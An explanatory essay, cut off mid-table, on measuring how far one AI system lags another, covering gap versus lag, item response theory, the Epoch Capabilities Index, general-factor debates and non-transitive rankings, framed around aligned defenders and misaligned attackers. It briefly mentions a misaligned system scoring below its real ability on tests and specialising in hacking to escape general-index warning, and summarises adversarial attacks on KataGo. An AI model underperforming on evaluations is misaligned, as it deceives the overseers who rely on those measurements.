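# How Far Behind Is One AI System? Capability Lag as a Profile Across Domains

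## What it means for one AI system to lag another

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned when it pursues something else. Some proposals for keeping very capable AI safe rely on aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones, for instance by finding and patching software flaws before a hostile system can use them. The defender may well be the less capable of the two. If so, how far behind is it, and is there a single answer?

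An AI model can write excellent code and read diagrams badly, so two models might be close in one kind of work and far apart in another. Officials, journalists and researchers usually express the lag as a number of months, saying that one company's or country's models are "four months behind" another's, as if capability were a single quantity. Even for one kind of work, a figure in months depends on several choices that the phrase doesn't specify.

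### Gap and lag

A chart of capability over time can show two AI systems as two rising curves. The vertical distance between the curves on a given day is the capability gap, measured in points, success rates or odds. The horizontal distance is the capability lag, measured in days or months. Today's lag is the time since the leader's curve first reached the trailing system's current score.

In symbols, let $C_d(t)$ be the trailing system's score at time $t$ in domain $d$, a domain being a family of tasks that testers measure together, such as cyber operations or science. Let $F_d(t)$ be the best score the leader has reached by then. The gap is $F_d(t) - C_d(t)$, and the lag is

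$$L_d(t) = t - \min\{s : F_d(s) \ge C_d(t)\}$$

A developer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and compared them with closed models, which stay on their owners' servers. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several hard tests. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stood at 60. So the lag was 3.4 months and the gap was 9 points. (yaroslavvb uses "gap" for the months, as many people do.)

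*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures of the same kind. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. "Frontier" means the best performance any system has reached by a given date, though in practice the term usually covers only released systems.

Under this formula, a system can have a positive lag even after it has caught up. Suppose the leader stops improving and the trailing system reaches the same level five months later. The gap is then zero, but the lag is five months, because the leader reached that level five months earlier. The leader has already had that head start, which may or may not have harmed the defender. A lag is therefore safest to read alongside the gap.

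### Turning test scores into a scale

Both distances need a vertical axis, and raw percentage scores make a poor one. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Both scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems, which were too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

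Item response theory deals with this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, on one scale. Psychometricians developed it for exams. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions, and uses the simplest version of the theory, which has one parameter for each question:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

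Here $p$ is the chance that a model solves a task, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\delta$ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above.

Testers can't observe ability $\theta$ or difficulty $\delta$ directly, so they estimate both from a table of which models solved which tasks. A computer searches for the values that best fit the table. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves hard tasks gets a high ability estimate.

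The arithmetic is easier in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this model the odds are $e^{\theta - \delta}$. When two models attempt the same task its difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds is the same on every task, easy or hard. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds of solving a task. (One unit of $\theta$ is then about 174 points, and 200 points roughly triple the odds.)

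On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in the spring evaluation and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. GPT-5.5's expected success rate rises to 93% where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time, and to 99% where it succeeds 90% of the time. The same gap in points can therefore mean a large difference in success rates on difficult tasks and a small one on easy tasks.

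The fixed ratio also depends on the assumption that each model has a single ability. A model that is very good at hacking and mediocre at chemistry gets one $\theta$ somewhere in between, unless the testers fit the two domains separately. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many published lags rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single "general capability" scale built from 41 benchmarks. The index takes a model's average score on each whole benchmark, where CAISI takes individual tasks, and it adds a slope to the formula:

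$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b [C_m - D_b])$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

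The index combines many benchmarks because no single test can rank both old and new models. A 2023 model scores close to zero on the hardest recent tests, and a 2026 model scores close to 100% on the old ones. If one model took an old test and a test of medium difficulty, and another took the medium test and a new one, the medium test puts both models and all three tests on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the index, which placed all 179 models using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

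The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150, just as the Celsius scale can be fixed by setting the freezing and boiling points of water to 0 and 100.

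ECI points probably don't all represent the same amount of capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing between models comes from the choice of the logistic curve, and that other curves could fit the benchmark data just as well while spacing the models differently. Test scores can support a claim that one model is better than another, but they give much weaker support to a claim about how much better it is.

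This objection applies more to the gap than to the lag. Relabelling the vertical axis can change the gap in points, but as long as the models stay in order, it doesn't change the date on which the leader first passed a given level. A lag calculated directly from dated scores therefore stays the same.

The lag in time and the gap in score can change by very different amounts. Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.00 in the dated scores that Epoch AI compiled that September. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that level, on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 lagged the frontier by 153 days on release. The frontier was then at 158.55, a gap of 7.55 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71. The gap grew to 10.71 points, while the lag grew only to 156 days.

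A small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months, because the frontier rises in steps. The lower end of Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 is 149.37, less than two points below its estimated score. At 149.37, the matching model would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag on release day would be 256 days, over three months longer than at the estimated score.

### From points to months

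The commonly cited "four months" comes from a finding by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, reported in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 1 June, that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the closed frontier since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. They then averaged the intervals. The average gap over the same days was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

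An 8-point gap equals a four-month lag only if the frontier gains 2 points a month. One forum analysis estimated that frontier models gained 1.25 points a month from April 2024 on, which would make the lag 6.4 months. Epoch's own later trend line rises 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. At that rate, the lag would be 6.9 months. Epoch found that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, which would make it 16 months.

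The gap in points is the same in all of these, so the lag in months depends on how fast the leader improves. The gap can also grow while the lag stays constant. A four-month lag meant 2 points at the pace of the non-reasoning models and means nearly 5 at the pace since. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a defender that stays four months behind will still fall further behind in points.

The frontier's speed explains only part of the difference between 4 months and 6.4. On Epoch's dated scores, the frontier rose from 155.07 on 11 December 2025 to 161.71 on 23 April 2026, about 1.5 points a month and well short of 2. The rest comes from how Epoch treats near-ties. It counts an open-weight model as caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled fits of the index, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher,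 the average lag grew to six months. The six-month figure seems better for a question about defence, since a defender that comes out ahead of its attacker in only one resampling out of twenty has probably not caught up.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the ECI it scores 152.02, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost seven months before. The spread was wider for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which the agency had fixed in advance and which includes non-public tests, it was about eight months behind.

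### One lag or a list of lags

All of the ECI and overall CAISI figures above compress many abilities into one score before anyone reads off a date. The alternative is to apply the formula to each domain separately and keep the results apart. The outcome is a lag profile, a list with one entry for each domain:

$$\left(L_{\text{cyber}},\ L_{\text{persuasion}},\ L_{\text{science}},\ L_{\text{planning}}\right)$$

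A system's lag can differ between domains. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a December 2025 model overall but to a February 2026 model in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer cyber lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. A single index can also understate a specialised system's ability. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable within its own domain. An attacking system trained almost only for hacking might therefore appear far behind the defending system on the index.

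People disagree about how to use the profile. Some think one number is nearly enough, because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others (statisticians call this shared dimension a general factor). Others think the profile itself is the answer, and that no average or other summary of it is the uniquely correct measure of lag. Still others think only the decisive domains count, those where a large enough advantage would let an attacker win outright. In their view, a defender could trail badly in every other domain and still be safe.

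### What the measured lags compare

Most measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nobody can yet measure the lag between an aligned defender and a misaligned attacker, because testers have no reliable way to tell which systems are misaligned, and a misaligned system might have reason to score below its real ability.

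The available comparisons are a proxy for that case because they involve real systems with known release dates, and one group persistently trails the other. The proxy is imperfect, with some errors overstating the lag and others understating it.

Trailing developers learn from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which cannot be determined from today's lag. Today's lag is also an imperfect guide to how far a defender's system would trail a hostile one.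 A defender that cannot study the hostile system's outputs could fall further behind than open-weight models have. But if one company built both systems, they would share most of their data and methods, and the lag might be shorter than any between rival firms.

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low, even for the comparison it makes. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Second, the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models. The second reason matters more for defence, since the attacker could be a system that no outsider has tested.

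A real attacker and defender may also have unequal resources, since each would have whatever computing power it could get. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same limit on how much text it could read and write per task, which is the right way to compare abilities. But a defender with ten times the attacker's computing power might do much better than its lag suggests, and one with a tenth of it might do much worse.

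## The view that one number is nearly enough

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. AI models show the same pattern, and in most studies it is stronger than in people. If the pattern is strong enough, a model's overall score is a fair guide to its performance on almost any task, and a defender four months behind overall is also about four months behind in cyber operations and in science. Advocates of a single number argue that any remaining differences between domains are small enough to ignore.

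### How closely test scores move together

Epoch AI checked this on 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, and 0.68 means they do so about 75% of the time. So a mathematics test is nearly as good a guide to a model's coding ability as a second coding test.

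Correlations compare two benchmarks at a time, while principal component analysis takes all of them together. It treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores, so the models together form a cloud. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, the cloud would be round and no direction would stand out. The cloud would be a line if they all measured one thing, and the first component would then account for all the variance, or spread, in the scores.

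Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Greg Burnham wrote just after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component explained about half the variance, whereas with a few dozen unrelated benchmarks it would have explained only a few per cent. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores higher on this component does better across all the benchmarks. Because random data also produces a first component by chance, Burnham ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape. The first component of the real data explained much more variance than the random ones, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

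More complete data give a larger share. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and analysed the 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component held 79.4% of the variance, and only one factor passed the comparison with random data. The correlations alone would lead one to expect a share of about this size. If $k$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component holds a share of

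$$r + \frac{1 - r}{k}$$

The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, which gives 81% for twelve benchmarks.

Zhu also ran a prediction test that bears more directly on whether one number is enough. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. Zhu removed each of the four in turn and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. An advocate of one number can fairly say that using three factors added only four percentage points. But the other three work benchmarks stayed in the average each time, which made the prediction easier, and none of the twelve measures persuasion.

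*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper treats this result partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. If that is right, high correlations among popular tests are weak evidence about domains those tests leave out.

### Models of different ages and sizes

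Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two the same way, but a four-month lag separates models much closer in age.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the table empty, and concentrated on the 19 models that had scores on all of five core benchmarks. The first component held 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still held 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. So a model that is good for its age at one thing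 tends to be good for its age at the others, which is probably the best reply the advocate has. (Part of the 77% comes from using so few benchmarks. With five unrelated ones, the first component would still hold 20%.)

Krakauer nevertheless thinks the general factor is weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, and argues that release dates can't explain it because each period is so short. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so the earlier models had more time to spread out in overall ability, which raises correlations between benchmarks. With seven models in each group, chance could also account for much of the difference. In the last period, when reasoning models arrived,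 the first component explained only 64% of the variance, but that figure comes from four models on four benchmarks. No second factor passed the comparison with random data in any of the analyses large enough to test.

Zhu also adjusted for release date, on the newer data. In a three-factor version of the analysis, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change is very wide, from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

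The general factor may also reflect model size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 reasoning and language tasks. A single factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and it tracked the models' number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size and that researchers have mistaken it for a capability. Controlling for size cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

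The evidence that the factor is an illusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns's preferred statistical model includes size, and in it three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version that leaves size out, and changes only the shape of the curve linking ability to scores, gives almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve seems to have produced the split. An advocate can also accept Kearns's finding. If making a model larger improves it at everything, then size is a cause of general ability, and the models stay in the same order whatever the factor is called.

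These replies are less convincing for leading models that are close together. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) found that one factor dominates across the full range of models, but that frontier models vary along roughly three to five "effective dimensions", or 5.7 on a more varied set of 31 benchmarks. The 5.7 figure doesn't necessarily mean there are five or six distinct abilities. The usual formula for effective dimensions divides one by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. If one component had 40% of the variance and noise were spread evenly over the other thirty, the formula would give 5.8 dimensions.

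*ReLE* (2026) tested Chinese models in 22 areas and found an average correlation between areas of only 0.26, which is harder for the advocate to explain. At that level, a first component would account for about 29% of the variance. The advocate could reply that some models lost marks for failing to follow the test's format, which *ReLE* distinguishes from a lack of ability. Such errors would lower the correlations even if a single ability underlay all the scores.

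Zhu's predictions of a missing work benchmark had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent, their predicted scores must differ by about 0.86 standard deviations for the overall average to rank them correctly on that benchmark nine times in ten. Models released years apart can easily differ by that much, but two leading models released a few months apart may not.

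### Sparse data and the choice of statistical model

Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Burnham estimated each missing score from the model's five nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest, which is close to what the analysis was meant to find out. Zhu didn't fill in missing scores and still found a dominant component, so the general factor doesn't depend on those estimates.

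Missing scores also distort simple averages. A model that has taken only hard tests will look worse than an equally able model that has taken only easy ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) found that averages produce substantially misleading rankings when data are sparse and questions vary widely in difficulty, and that item response theory (IRT) recovers the true order. An advocate of one number therefore has reason to prefer a fitted scale such as the ECI to an average of percentages.

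But IRT may not suit AI data. AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and the models' abilities may bunch together instead of following a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 conditions, using question difficulties and ability distributions from six real benchmarks. They set the abilities themselves, so they could check the estimates from four tools. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the volume sometimes ranked models unreliably, particularly when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

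An advocate can answer that this is a problem with estimating the scale, which more models and better checks would reduce, and that it is weak evidence on whether a single scale exists. The ECI also avoids part of the difficulty by fitting a few dozen whole benchmarks, while other methods fit thousands of separate questions. But it still has too few models to work with, because only a handful are near the frontier at any one time, and the order of those models is what matters for lag.

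*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, objects that IRT builds in its own definition of ability. Suppose two models each correctly answer a different one of two questions, so both score 50%. In versions of the theory that give each question a slope, the model that solved the question with the steeper slope gets the higher ability estimate. CAISI's one-parameter version doesn't do this when both models take the same questions, but the ECI has slopes. The advocate can reply that a test should count for more if it separates strong models from weak ones sharply, which seems right if there is only one ability. If there are several, the steepest slopes will tend to go to the tests that most resemble the others, and an unusual skill will count for little.

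### One underlying ability, or many that developers pay for

Burnham's second component suggests one reason why scores move together. It gave positive weight to tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was barely distinguishable from chance, which favors using one number, but it is probably more than noise because it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time.

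Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of them together.

Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. Write a model's score in domain $d$ as

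$$s_d = w_d\,g + e_d$$

where $w_d$ is a positive weight and $e_d$ is whatever is peculiar to that model in that domain. In the deep world, $g$ is the model's underlying ability. In the contingent world, $g$ is the amount of money, data and effort that its developer spent across the board. Newer models from richer companies have a higher $g$ in either case, and the correlations come out the same. Component analysis works only from the scores, so it can't tell an ability from a budget.

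AI history includes examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods for building AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He proposes comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a similar reason for expecting a single dimension: language models share this training objective, and it may outweigh whatever later training adds.

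Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. This is evidence against using perplexity as the one number, but not against using the ECI, because the later training did raise scores on a general index, either because its benefits spread from task to task or because developers trained for many tasks at once.

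Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. The stronger evidence, in Burnham's view, is that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be strange if progress in one area reliably carried over to the rest. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the specialised data might also bring broad improvement.

The difference matters little while every leading developer is trying to build a model that does everything, but it matters much more for a misaligned system that trains itself, or for one that somebody trains only to attack computer networks. In the deep world, a system that got much better at hacking would get better at everything else too, so its overall score would give fair warning. In the contingent world, the system could put all its effort into hacking because it wouldn't need to serve customers.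 A general index would then give little warning, because raising one of 41 benchmark scores from 40% to 90% moves their simple average by only 1.2 points.

In the contingent world, a defender could also specialise by keeping up in hacking while falling behind in most other areas, but in the deep world it would have to catch up overall.

The existing data provide little evidence on either case, because few of the models researchers test are specialists. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, counted 11 coding specialists among 12,668 main entries, and no models that developers had adapted for medicine, law or education.

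Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models have not trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If they do, that is evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, so the well-known unusual tests may make models look less general than they are.

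## The view that lag is a profile with no single summary

Even a strong general factor leaves part of each model's ability unexplained. Some researchers think that part is often large enough that "how far behind?" needs a separate answer for each domain. Even Ho and colleagues, who built the original version of the ECI, accept that which of two models is ahead may depend on the domain.

### Dominance and weights

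One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. It is then more capable overall, for any positive weighting of the domains. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, call this principle Strong Pareto and argue that any systematic account of overall value begins with it.

Dominance is no help when each system leads somewhere. Say system B is six months behind system A in cyber, while A is three months behind B in persuasion. If cyber has weight $w$ and persuasion has weight $1-w$, B's overall lag in months is

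$$6w - 3(1-w) = 9w - 3$$

A is ahead if cyber gets more than a third of the weight, and B is ahead if it gets less. The test scores don't determine the weights.

When one system leads in every domain, it ranks first under any weights, but the size of its lead still depends on them. An invented system that trails the leader by 1 month in maths, 2 months in science and 12 months in cyber is 5 months behind with equal weights. With a weight of 0.8 on cyber and 0.1 on each of the others, it is 9.9 months behind. If the 0.8 goes to maths instead, the lag is 2.2 months.

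No past version of the leader matches today's trailing system in every domain, so looking for one doesn't avoid the need for weights. Six months ago, the leader was already better at cyber than the trailing system is now, but still worse at maths and science. If the leader's abilities only rose, every version from twelve months ago until one month ago was ahead of today's trailing system in some domains and behind it in others.

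"More capable" works like "healthier", which D'Ambrosio and Hedden analyse in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. Suzy may have a better heart than Bill but worse joints. Several reasonable ways of combining the two give different answers about who is healthier. Some philosophers conclude that neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards saying that one of them is, but that it is indeterminate which. On both accounts, some overall claims still hold. Suppose everyone agrees that cyber deserves between a third and four-fifths of the weight in the invented profile, with the rest split equally. The lag is then between 5 and 9.9 months. It is true that the system is at least five months behind, but choosing a single figure within the range would be arbitrary.

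Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that using equal weights is itself a strong claim, that all abilities matter equally. Equal weights also make the result depend on how somebody divided up the domains. In the invented profile, splitting cyber into two domains would raise its share from a third to a half. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to remove this second problem, called Nash averaging, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It treats an evaluation as a game and takes the weights from the game's equilibrium, so adding a copy of an existing test changes nothing. Applied to Atari video games, it put human players level with the best AI agents of the time. But the equilibrium comes from the scores alone, which don't measure how much damage a lead in cyber could do.

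Lags are also hard to combine when domains are measured on different kinds of scale. Testers might only be able to rank systems on persuasion, for example, but measure time saved on science tasks in hours. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses concepts whose dimensions differ in this way. An existing theorem appears to rule out any acceptable way of combining such scales, though Hedden and Nebel argue that it relies on too narrow an idea of measurement. Expressing every lag in months helps by giving all the domains the same unit. But adding the months together still assumes that a month is worth the same in every domain, even though a month's progress may be large in one and almost zero in another.

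### Ranking by majority

Another way to avoid weights is to use only the order of the systems in each domain. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this can't work in general. With three or more systems, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions: a system ahead of another in every domain must rank above it overall, no single domain may always decide the overall ranking, and the overall order of two systems must depend only on their order in each domain.

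Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the problem in real benchmark data. They used results for older language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, and let each measurement cast one vote. These are three models' results in formal logic, where higher accuracy is better and lower time and length are better:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
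|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Ranking the models by who wins on most of the three measures therefore produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

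Averaging each model's ranks prevents circular orderings, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank and moved GPT-3.5 ahead overall. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

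These counts probably overstate the difficulty for capability lag, because speed and brevity often trade off against accuracy, whereas scores in different domains mostly rise together. Gordienko and colleagues also show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when the data have enough structure. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each measurement ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements the researchers examined.

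### Strength that runs in circles

Circles can also arise in direct contests. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and game theorists call such a game non-transitive. Ratings such as Elo, which chess players use, can't represent it. Elo gives each player $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

This is the curve from the simplest version of item response theory, with an opponent in place of a task. Balduzzi and colleagues show that such ratings can reproduce the true win rates only if, for every three players,

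$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ji}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ik}$$

When $i$ usually beats $j$, $j$ usually beats $k$ and $k$ usually beats $i$, every probability on the left is above a half and every one on the right is below a half, so the two sides can't be equal. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, Elo gives all three moves the same rating and predicts that each has an even chance of beating the others.

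Three Go programs beat one another in a circle. A version of AlphaGo that used a network for judging positions won 70% of its games against a second version that used a network for choosing moves. The second version beat a program called Zen every time, but Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Giving each player several skills and adding them up doesn't solve this, because a weighted sum of skills is again a single number. Balduzzi and colleagues instead gave each player two further numbers, $u$ and $v$, which describe something like style:

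$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j + u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

The extra terms depend on the pairing. With these terms, the formula predicted the right winner in all three cases, and its total prediction error across eight Go programs fell from 0.85 to 0.35.

The same results can also produce different ratings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites earlier work in which different rating systems gave vastly different answers on identical data that contained cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that anyone can manipulate Elo ratings by entering near-copies of a player. For example, adding copies of a weak player raises the rating of whoever beats that player.

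For defence, the most worrying example comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacking programs won more than 97% of games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned to do the same without help from a computer, and the weakness persisted after KataGo had trained against the attack. Ordinary good players would presumably beat the attacking programs and lose to KataGo, so the three can't be ranked in a single order. Benchmarks test each system on fixed tasks, so they can miss a weakness that only a particular opponent exploits.

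*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that non-transitive circles are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards the top, where results depend mostly on skill and less on style. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this pattern in human games played online. KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people without being near the level where results depend mostly on skill. It is unknown whether cyber attack and defence resemble Go in this respect, and most comparisons of AI systems don't test it because they never set one system against another.

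### Frameworks that report a profile

Several recent frameworks describe each system by a profile. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, following a leading theory of human abilities, and give each domain up to 10 points:

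| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
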